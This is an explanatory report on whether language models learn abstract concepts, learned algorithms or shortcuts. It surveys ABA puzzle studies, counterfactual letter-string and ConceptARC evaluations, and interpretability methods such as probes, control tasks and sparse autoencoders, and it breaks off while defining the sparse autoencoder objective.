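# Whether language models learn abstract concepts, algorithms or both, and how to tell

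## What does it mean for a language model to have a concept or an algorithm?

A language model is a computer system that learns from examples how to predict text, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT use this ability to answer questions, write code and solve puzzles. Researchers disagree about what a model has learned when it does these things well. It may have learned abstract concepts, which are patterns in its internal activity that each stand for one category, such as "plural" or "same as an earlier word", across many different inputs. It may have learned an algorithm, a series of steps that gives the right answer for every input of a certain kind. Or it may rely on stored examples and rules of thumb. All of these can produce the same answers to familiar questions, but they give different answers to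 unfamiliar ones, so the distinction matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model in conditions where it has not been tested.

### From tokens to predictions

Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains them for philosophers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It assigns each token an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out the same wherever the token appears. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel. Each head brings to every position in the text a weighted mix of information from other positions, with the largest weights on those most relevant in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head can carry information about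 "class" to the position of "it". The second part of the layer, a small network, then transforms the result at each position separately.

Each of these parts adds its output to a running sum at its position, called the residual stream. The list of numbers at one layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write text, it picks a likely token, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

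The network's weights determine what each part computes, and a large model has billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model on often trillions of words of text. The model repeatedly assigns probabilities to the next token in a passage, and an optimization procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers then turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

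Training a model to predict the next token does not specify how the network should make its predictions, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out. Some critics argue that a model trained this way only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason or follow rules. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because these critics mistake the training objective for a full description of what the system does.

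### Three senses of "explicit"

Much of the argument is about whether models have "explicit" rules, but people use the word for three different things. Designers can build a rule into a system, as they do in a pocket calculator. A network can learn a procedure, so that its weights carry out the same steps on every input although nobody wrote those steps down. A system can also state a rule in words. Each can occur without the others. For example, most native English speakers form questions correctly but could not explain how, and a chatbot could recite the method of long multiplication but multiply the numbers another way.

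The meaning of "implicit" varies in the same way. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found that a formula pairing each item with a role, such as "cats" with "subject", closely approximates activations in seven large language models. They call this structure implicit because nobody designed it into the networks. For Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a rule is explicit if the machine stores it as an expression and reads it, and implicit if it is part of the wiring. They pointed out that engineers can hard-wire a conventional computer's whole program. A machine with implicit rules in this sense may therefore still run an algorithm.

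In this report, an *implicit concept* is an internal pattern that represents the same category across varied inputs and affects the output. No general procedure is known to operate on it. A *learned algorithm* is a procedure in the trained weights that uses intermediate variables and applies the same steps to every input of a given type. *Built-in symbolic machinery* means rules, variables or program search that designers put into a system. A *heuristic* is a simple learned rule that works on only some inputs, and a *shortcut* is a heuristic that fits the training data or a test but differs from the intended rule.

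The word "known" matters in the first definition. McCoy and colleagues studied how networks represent their inputs but left open how later layers process those representations. If someone traced a general procedure that uses the role structure, that structure would count as part of a learned algorithm.

### One puzzle, four solvers

A small puzzle illustrates the differences. Each worked example has three items, and the third repeats either the first (an ABA pattern) or the second (ABB). The task is to complete a new pair by the same rule. The correct completion of *stone cloud* is *stone* after the example *lamp river lamp*, and *cloud* after *lamp river river*.

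*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on puzzles of this kind. Each puzzle came with two worked examples and used tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so associations between particular words were no help. The model completed 95 percent of the puzzles correctly. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) trained small networks from scratch on a version with one worked example, which allows an exact comparison of four possible solvers.

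One solver is a memorized table with an entry for every complete puzzle. Li and Webb's smallest vocabulary had 50 tokens. Each puzzle needs four different tokens and follows one of two rules, so the table would need 50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 2 = 11,054,400 entries. For their largest vocabulary, 10,000 tokens, it would need about 20 quadrillion. The networks in this comparison trained on two million puzzles, which would fill 18 percent of the table for the small vocabulary and about one ten-billionth of the table for the large one.

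A token-role association needs far less storage. Suppose that during training *lamp* and *stone* only ever fill the A role, and *river* and *cloud* only the B role. The solver can then look up the third item's usual role instead of comparing items. If that role is A, it answers with the first member of the new pair, and if it is B, with the second. This shortcut gives the right answer on every training puzzle.

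The third solver has an invariant "repeats the first" feature, an activation pattern that appears whenever the third item matches the first, whatever the words are. This feature is an implicit concept. It sorts the worked examples correctly, but a later step still has to turn the activation pattern into a word to complete the pair. If the network learned that step separately for each familiar word, it will fail on an unfamiliar pair.

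A rule over variables covers the whole task. It links A to the first item and B to the second, checks whether the third item matches A or B, links A and B to the new pair, and outputs the value of the variable that matched. *Variable binding* means linking a value to a role so that either can change independently. Yang and colleagues traced Llama3-70B's success to a circuit of attention heads that works roughly this way.

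| Solver | Familiar tokens, usual roles | New tokens | Familiar tokens, roles reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized table | Correct if training included the exact puzzle; otherwise no answer | No answer | No answer |
| Token-role association | Correct | A guess, since the tokens have no usual role | Wrong every time |
| "Repeats the first" feature | Pattern recognized, pair completed | Pattern recognized, but the pair may stay incomplete | Pattern recognized; correct if the last step ignores usual roles |
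| Rule over variables | Correct | Correct | Correct |

"New" tokens are ones that never occurred in such puzzles during training. An example of the reversed case is *river lamp river* followed by *cloud stone*, where the right answer is *cloud*. The association solver answers *stone*, the second member of the pair, because the word in third place, *river*, is a B word.

A solver using a slightly different association would also pass this test. If it picks whichever member of the new pair usually has the same role as the third item, it also answers *cloud*, because the reversal changed both words together. Testing with new tokens would reveal this association, and so would reversing the roles only in the worked example.

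Li and Webb trained networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, each tied to one role in training. These networks were near-perfect on ordinary puzzles but failed on reversed ones. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed both tests, even when each token had only one role in training.

### Where the dispute comes from

In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists proposed modeling the mind as a network of simple units with adjustable connections and no stored symbolic expressions. The philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn objected that such networks could not explain why anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who had learned English by memorizing a phrase book might understand one sentence but not the other, since a person can learn any page without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn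 explained systematicity by proposing that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so anyone who can form one can form the other.

They also anticipated the reply that a network might have one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one loved". They objected that if each is a single feature with no internal structure, nothing connects the two, so this doesn't explain why people who can think one thought can always think the other. The same objection applies to a puzzle solver with one feature for "*lamp* in role A" and an unrelated one for "*lamp* in role B", because what it learns about *lamp* in one role doesn't help it in the other.

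Millière and Buckner describe this as a dilemma for connectionists, whose networks either fail to capture systematicity or capture it merely by implementing a classical symbol system. The psychologist Gary Marcus developed the argument using variables. The rule "the third item repeats the first" holds for any item, so a learner who has the rule seems to need a placeholder that any item can fill. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues used ABA and ABB patterns in work with infants to argue that human cognition includes symbol processing. This history is one reason Yang and colleagues regard the task as a model case of abstraction.

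Paul Smolensky, a connectionist cognitive scientist, rejected both halves of the dilemma. He argued that a network's states can have constituent parts, but that each part is a pattern spread over many units, and the parts are combined using an operation from algebra called the tensor product. He also denied that this makes networks mere implementations of classical symbols. In the view he called limitivism, networks match a symbol system only in the limit and approximate it in practice.

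McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, offer evidence for this view. When they edited the activations of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, to move an item from one role to another, the output changed as predicted about 90 percent of the time. This success rate is high enough to show that the model depends on the structure, and the researchers interpret the failures as a sign that the structure is inexact. The edits could also have failed because the researchers' formula doesn't exactly match the model's own scheme.

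In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) think that much of the disagreement can be resolved with three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level covers the processes and representations that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers their physical form. In the puzzle, "complete the pair by the same rule" is a computational description that fits all four solvers to the extent that they succeed, but the solvers differ at the algorithmic level.

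Griffiths and colleagues use symbols at the computational level, to describe the problems that people and networks face. They expect neural networks to give the better account at the algorithmic level, which concerns how those problems are solved. Whether or not that expectation proves right, they warn that behaviour consistent with logic or grammar does not prove that a system uses rules of logic or grammar internally. To show that it does, they write, researchers need new kinds of behavioural evidence or a deeper understanding of how networks produce their behaviour.

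### Prototypes, programs and tiers of understanding

Two recent schemes divide the algorithmic level. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, distinguishes two kinds of abstraction in *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI* (2023). Prototype-centred abstraction groups things by similarity. For example, a system can compare a new image with stored prototypes of faces by measuring the distance between them. Program-centred abstraction merges several specialized functions into one with open slots, such as a function that sorts any list. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, add that distance is a matter of degree, whereas two programs either share a structure exactly or do not. Judgements by similarity therefore become less reliable as inputs move away from the prototypes, but a correct program does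 not.

Chollet illustrates the steps in between with addition. The least abstract is a function that takes no input and returns 4, for "two plus two". The next is "two plus *x*", a list of stored answers for different values of *x*, one of them deliberately wrong. This function is somewhat abstract, since *x* can vary, but it can't give an answer for values that aren't on the list.

The next stage is an algorithm that adds any two whole numbers in binary form. It adds the digits column by column while ignoring carries, works out the carries separately, shifts them one place to the left, and repeats this with the two results until no carries remain. For 2 + 3, the sum without carries is 1 and the shifted carries come to 4. Adding 1 and 4 produces 5 and no carries, so the procedure stops. Chollet's later stages are systems that write such programs themselves when given a new problem, and finally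 systems that do so from very few examples. In 2024 Knoop and Chollet placed the language models of that time somewhere between the list and the algorithm.

The two kinds of abstraction are more alike than they look. A solver for the ABA puzzle could store the average activation for each pattern and assign a new example to the pattern with the nearer average. This works on new words if activations are close because the examples share a pattern of repetition, but not if they are close because the examples share words. In the first case, similarity alone yields a "repeats the first" feature as general as the first half of the rule.

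Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort the evidence by what a model connects. They take understanding to be, at bottom, a grasp of connections, and they tie each of three tiers to a kind of mechanism:

- Conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing. Their main case is a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.
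- State-of-the-world understanding connects such features with one another, as in the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorized facts with a compact circuit that generates them.

Implicit concepts belong in the conceptual tier and learned algorithms in the principled one. The middle tier shows that storing a fact is sometimes the right solution. Memorizing is a shortcoming only where there is a rule to learn, and no procedure could derive Jordan's profession from general principles. People disagree about what counts as "understanding", but the mechanisms can be real whether or not they qualify.

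### Why the categories form a range

There are many intermediate cases between a full table and a full rule. A network may compare items properly for common words and fall back on associations for rare ones, or recognize a pattern in general but complete it only in part. Li and Webb produced a range of such cases by varying the share of tokens with a fixed role from none to all. They then swapped the average activations for the two patterns inside the trained networks and counted how often the answer switched to the one the opposite rule would give. This happened in 98 percent of puzzles when no token had a fixed role and in almost none when every token did. However, a network that relies a little on each method in every puzzle can get the same average score as one that uses the rule for some words and the association for others.

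The architecture lets a model run several methods at once. Every head and every small network adds its output to the same residual stream, so a stored association and a general comparison can both influence the prediction, pushing it the same way on ordinary inputs and opposite ways on reversed ones. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a single model contains both higher-tier mechanisms and cruder heuristics. They would rather ask which mechanisms handle a given task than which tier language models as a class belong to.

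The balance can also change during training. With vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens, Li and Webb's networks reached 95 percent accuracy using a method that exchanging activations hardly disturbed. The exchange began to switch their answers only after much longer training, and then the effect rose sharply. The networks were highly accurate both early and late, but they used different methods.

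## Do correct answers show that a model has grasped a rule?

A correct answer is good evidence for a rule only if a solver without the rule would probably have got it wrong. In base 9, for example, a column carries over at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 35 is 63. A solver that can add in any base answers 63, while one that knows only ordinary addition answers 62. But 12 + 21 is 33 in both bases, because neither column reaches nine. Both solvers would get full marks on a test made up of sums like this, so the test needs to include sums on which their answers differ.

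*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes how to produce such inputs, called counterfactual tasks, by changing a condition that people normally take for granted, such as the use of base 10. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on the changed task as on the original, while a model whose procedure depends on the usual condition should do worse. GPT-4 and three other models beat chance on most of the changed tasks but did worse than on the originals, so their ability seemed partly general and partly tied to familiar conditions.

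Passing or failing the changed task doesn't settle whether a model has grasped the rule. The model may pass by using a different shortcut that also gives the right answers, like the association that still worked when the roles were reversed in the ABA puzzle. It may also have the rule but fail because it lacks some other skill the task needs.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies as a simple way to study how people make analogies. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the one after it. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave problems of this kind to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. Some were harder than this example, such as those with a reversed or doubled target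 string. GPT-3 scored higher than the students overall, and the same types of problem tended to be difficult for both. The researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

Critics replied that the ordinary alphabet is so common in training text that a model might do well through familiarity alone. In February 2024 Lewis and Mitchell, in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tested this by changing the alphabet. Two other critics, Damian Hodel and Jevin West, had put all 26 letters in a new order, which they gave to the model in the prompt. Their alphabet begins *x y l k w b f z*, and *j r q a h v g m* comes later in it. The same problem then looks like this:

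| Alphabet | Example | New string | Answer by the rule | Answer from the ordinary alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | *a b c d* → *a b c e* | *i j k l* | *i j k m* | *i j k m* |
| Shuffled | *q a h v* → *q a h g* | *k w b f* | *k w b z* | *k w b g* |

Changing the alphabet doesn't always change the correct answer. One of Lewis and Mitchell's prompts swapped only *b* and *u* and then gave *i j k l* as the new string, so *i j k m* is correct in either alphabet.

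Their fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but three GPT models did much worse with the changed ones. Averaged over all alphabets, people got 75 percent of these problems right, compared with 49 percent for GPT-3 and 45 percent for GPT-4. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly (26 percent for people and 20 percent for GPT-4), and the alphabet made little difference.

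Lewis and Mitchell also varied a puzzle in which the solver fills the missing cell in a grid of digits. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 percent when the missing cell was no longer always in the bottom right corner, but hardly changed when symbols replaced the digits. People coped with both changes. Since one change can hurt a model's accuracy much more than another, testing a single variation is not enough to show which features of a task the model's method depends on.

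Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, answered that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting, which language models were known to do badly. Finding the letter two places after *f* requires working out positions in an unfamiliar list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used code to look up the positions of letters, and its accuracy matched that of people. It did about as well on a newly shuffled alphabet, so it had not simply memorized published answers.

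This reply supports the claim that GPT-4 could find the rule, since it wrote correct explanations along with its correct answers. It is weaker evidence that difficulty with counting caused the errors. The researchers told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned in writing first, so either the code or the written reasoning could have caused the improvement. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that their models could usually name the next letter in a changed alphabet, so difficulty with counting explains errors on problems that skip a letter better than it explains errors on the simplest problems.

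The exchange also concerned what counts as a mistake. In one problem, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*, and the solver has to transform *h r q a j*. Sorting the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet gives *j r q a h*, while swapping the second and fourth letters gives *h a q r j*. Both rules fit the example, but the researchers marked only the first answer correct. Webb and colleagues found that 46 percent of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, as did 39 percent of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

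Newer models vary widely in accuracy. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 problems each, all in one shuffled alphabet. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 99 percent right when the problems used neighbouring letters and 97 percent when they skipped a letter. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, got 59 and 30 percent. People in an earlier study had scored 51.5 percent on the problems that skip a letter.

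GPT-5.4's result means that a shuffled alphabet is no longer a general obstacle for language models, but it doesn't show how the model solves the problems. The benchmark was already public, so the model may have been familiar with this alphabet. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because Long and colleagues marked answers by exact match, and a model that follows a different rule then scores the same as one that follows no rule. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3 percent of the letter-skipping problems in which one wrong letter has to be corrected. GPT-4 with code had earlier failed all ten problems of this type that it attempted, each time by following a valid alternative rule.

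### Right answers by unintended rules

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by asking for the rule as well as the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then transform a new test grid in the same way. ConceptARC has 480 test grids, built around 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside".

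The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which all reason in writing before they answer. The models saw the grids either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for each colour. They had to return an output grid and a rule in words. The researchers compared these with answers and rules from people who had solved the puzzles as images.

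They sorted the rules into three classes. In one puzzle, the intended transformation is to remove the top and bottom objects, and the models' rules for it happened to cover all three:

- **Intended.** Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions.
- **Correct but unintended.** Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This fits every example pair, but it has nothing to do with top and bottom.
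- **Wrong.** o3's rule was to remove all the smallest shapes, which does not fit every example pair.

Gemini's rule led to a wrong grid here, but an unintended rule can also give the right one. In another puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude listed the colour numbers that occurred least often and chose the second smallest, which happened to be the number of the colour in the middle of the row.

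The table gives the results, in percentages, when the models could also run code. The last column counts intended rules whether or not the grid was right. For text, that column is derived from the study's published breakdown.

| Solver and format | Correct grids | Correct grids with intended rule | Correct grids with unintended rule | Correct grids with wrong rule | All answers with intended rule |
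|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76 | 73 | 21 | 6 | 57 |
| Gemini, text | 60 | 72 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Claude, text | 55 | 80 | 9 | 9 | 58 |
| o3, images | 29 | 70 | 19 | 11 | 40 |
| Gemini, images | 6 | 79 | 4 | 18 | 24 |
| Claude, images | 7 | 58 | 6 | 33 | 14 |
| People, images | 73 | 91 | 4 | 5 | Not known |

When given the puzzles as text, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but 27 percent of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 9 percent for people. The human figure leaves out about a fifth of the rules, which were missing or too unclear to classify. If those rules resembled the rest, people gave both the correct grid and the intended rule on about two thirds of the puzzles, compared with 55 percent for o3.

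The classes depend on human judgement, though pairs of annotators agreed on 85 percent of a sample. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's stated rule stayed in the same class on only a little over half of them. The stated rule matched the output grid in more than 90 percent of cases, but that doesn't show whether it matches the computation inside the model.

A few examples always fit more than one rule, so an unintended rule isn't necessarily a mistake. But a rule that depends on colour numbers will fail if someone numbers the colours differently, even though the puzzle would look the same to a person. Beger and colleagues tried something similar with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, by replacing the digits with symbols such as *&* and *@*. Its accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell by 14 percentage points in each of two runs, but it still solved about 65 percent,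 so most of its success did not depend on the digits.

### Right rules with wrong answers

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. When a model reaches the right answer by an unintended rule, its performance overstates its competence. Performance can also understate competence. When the puzzles were presented as images, Gemini gave the intended rule for 24 percent of them but the right grid for only 6 percent, so judging it by its grids alone would miss most of the concepts it had recognized.

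Much of this gap seems to come from visual errors. The researchers found signs of them, such as a grid of the wrong size, in 77 percent of Gemini's answers and about half of o3's. Models can also have trouble writing out the answer. Given the puzzles as text, o3 scored 80 percent on those about counting, where the output is often a single row or column, compared with 61 percent for people. It scored only 47 percent on puzzles about removing stray marks, where the solver has to reproduce most of the grid, while people scored 89 percent.

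The two errors can also cancel out, which makes accuracy look like a better measure of a model's grasp of the concepts than it is. With text, Claude gave some other rule for about a fifth of its correct grids and the intended rule for 30 percent of its incorrect ones. Its totals were still close, with 55 percent of the grids right and the intended rule given for 58 percent of the puzzles.

A defender of language models could use this distinction to excuse any failure, and a critic could attribute any success to a shortcut, but both explanations can be tested. If an unrelated difficulty is hiding a competence, the model should answer correctly once that difficulty is removed, as Webb and colleagues tried to show by giving GPT-4 code. If a success depends on an irrelevant cue, it should disappear once the cue is removed, as part of GPT-5.2's success did when symbols replaced the digits.

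### Success on some inputs but not others

A general rule should work on every input of its kind, so another way to detect partial rules is to test the same rule on many inputs. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 concepts. Each has three example pairs and ten test grids, while the original puzzles have three test grids. The researchers tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent.

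On about 70 percent of the puzzles, the model was right on some grids and wrong on others. With only one test grid per puzzle, each of these would have counted as solved or failed depending on which grid the researchers chose. The model may have found a rule that only partly matched the intended one, or it may have found the right rule and made mistakes in applying it. We can't tell which from the scores. But the errors were not spread evenly, and there were many puzzles on which the model was reliable. If it had had the same independent 63 percent chance of success on every grid, it would have gotten every grid right on only about 1 percent of the puzzles, fewer than it did.

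Mondorf and colleagues trained a much smaller network from scratch on the example pairs, and its results give some support to the idea of partial rules. The network solved all ten test grids in 2 percent of the puzzles when it had three pairs per puzzle, and in 58 percent when it had 24. More examples rule out more of the unintended rules that fit by coincidence, although they also give the network more practice.

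The researchers also compared activations in the larger models. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar activations even when their rules and layouts differed. One would expect this pattern if the models had an implicit concept of the operation. But the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the answers changed, so they could not say whether the models use such a concept.

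Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models could use one rule in several ways. For each of 400 ARC puzzles, a model had to do five things besides solving it:

- write a program that carries out the transformation
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow the rule
- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

Five leading models solved 63 to 89 percent of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 percent.

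Some of this drop comes from having to pass five tests instead of one, and some comes from unreliability. GPT-5.4 passed every test on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both. To separate the two effects, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles it had initially passed in full. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5 percent of trials, and the same test given five times exposed one in 20.2 percent. Repetition alone would therefore have exposed most of the failures on these puzzles, and varying the tests added fairly few.

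### People use shortcuts too

A model that takes a shortcut may still have the rule. People take shortcuts too, and few would conclude from this that people have no general rules. Lewis and Mitchell's participants got a quarter of even the simplest letter-string problems wrong, and psychologists have found that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion.

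Still, people's accuracy on simple letter strings held up when the alphabet changed, while the GPT models' accuracy fell. The rules that people wrote for ConceptARC mentioned objects and shapes more often than the models' rules did, and cells, rows and numbers less often. But the ConceptARC comparison is weakened by the fact that people saw colours and the models saw digits. Nobody has tested whether people would also use the digits if given the puzzles as text.

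Researchers can also compare how people and models learn a rule. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, adapted an experiment in which people learned the meaning of an invented adjective such as "wudsy". Participants saw small sets of objects that came in three sizes, three colours and three shapes. They picked the objects they thought were wudsy, then learned which choices were right. A rule could be as simple as "blue", combine properties, as in "blue or small, but not both", or depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only medium-sized object". The language models received the objects as text.

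The order in which people learn such rules, and the mistakes they make on the way, are more informative than their final accuracy. Suppose the rule is "blue or small, but not both" and a learner believes it is just "blue". Of the 27 possible objects, the learner will be right about the 18 that are medium or large and wrong about all nine small ones. A different mistaken belief would produce a different set of errors.

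Until then, symbolic programs had best matched people's behaviour on this task. These programs combine built-in logical operators, such as *and*, *or* and *not*, into possible rules and estimate how probable each rule is given the examples. Across four experiments, Loo and colleagues found that language models fit human behaviour at least as well. The language models also made different predictions from these programs about which rules people infer, so the researchers think it unlikely that the models are just a neural version of the symbolic programs.

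This undermines the argument that neural networks need built-in logic to match people on such tasks, but it doesn't show that the models have learned logical operators. A model fits well when it is right and wrong in roughly the same places as people, so one that never made a mistake would fit badly. Loo and colleagues point out that a network might use operators that work only on some inputs, or might rely on resemblance instead of logic. How people themselves solve the task is also disputed, so a model's similarity to them doesn't show which method it uses.

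### Rules described but never shown

All of the tests so far give the model examples, which always leave room for an unintended rule. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead described the rules of invented languages and gave no sample sentences. The languages had features that are rare or unknown in real ones, so a model that followed familiar word patterns would often produce the wrong output. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five models: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, Qwen with written reasoning, and Qwen without it.

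The researchers were arguing against a strong version of the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. In this version, surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, are enough to explain everything a model writes. The experiments used three kinds of prompt to compare these patterns with the meaning of the instructions. Some prompts mentioned a feature without telling the model to use it, to check that the model was not just repeating what it had read. Others told the model to ignore similarities in meaning that would normally matter. The third kind asked for translations into forms that looked very different from ordinary language, and the researchers checked the translations against an answer key.

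For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instructions, and for most rules most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The models differed a good deal, and Llama, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, showed weaker effects. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that surface patterns alone can't explain these results, because those patterns made the correct outputs unlikely.

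That is a strong case against the most extreme view, but it supports only a broad alternative. The researchers checked whether outputs moved in the direction the rule predicts, which can happen even if a model doesn't follow the rule every time. The prompt also stated each rule, so the models didn't have to discover it. A model could follow such instructions with a general procedure that links each part of the description to its role, or with many heuristics for common kinds of instruction. Zimmerman and colleagues leave open which kind of abstraction the models used.

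## How can a concept be found inside a model?

A model's behaviour alone doesn't show how it reaches an answer, so researchers also examine the activations it computes along the way. To establish that a model has an implicit concept such as "plural", they must find an internal pattern that accompanies plurals in general, not just certain words, and show that changing this pattern changes what the model writes. Some methods only look for the pattern, and they support weaker conclusions than methods that also change it.

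### Reading a property with a linear probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b* to get a score, and turns the score into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Suppose a model's activations contained two numbers instead of the thousands in a real model, and were (0, 1) for *cat*, (1, 1) for *cats*, (1, 3) for *dog* and (2, 3) for *dogs*. A probe for "plural" could use the weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. Its score is twice the first number minus the second, which is −1 for both singular words and 1 for both plurals. The formula turns these scores into probabilities of 27 and 73 percent that the word is plural. The probe needs both activation numbers because the first is 1 for both *cats*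 and *dog*, and the second is the same for a word and its plural.

Training changes the probe but not the model. If the probe also works on words it was not trained on, the activations contain information about number that a weighted sum can extract. This result doesn't show whether the model itself extracts that information.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so its success might come mostly from that training rather than from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve all the information in a text, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. For example, a probe for parts of speech could recognize "walk" and memorize that it is usually a verb, even if the model had no concept of a verb.

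To measure this, they built control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as an adverb. Since grammar is no help with such labels, the probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on ELMo, a language network from 2018, with these results in percent:

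| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units did nearly as well on random labels, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3 percent accuracy. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes words easier to tell apart.

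Critics have questioned how much a control task can measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it removes the ambiguity of real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has a single label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell sharply when the probes were given activations from an untrained network instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize. Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept.

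### Finding concepts without labels

In the two-number example, changing any noun from singular to plural adds (1, 0). According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, models represent many concepts this way, as directions in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present. *Emergence of Abstractions* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found linear separation for truthfulness, time and space. These results cover only particular concepts and don't show that models represent every concept linearly.

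A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought of and labelled. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that looks for directions without labels. It has a long list of features, each with a direction *d* and a strength *f*, and rebuilds each activation by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths. If *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation, training minimizes

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

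The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its weight.

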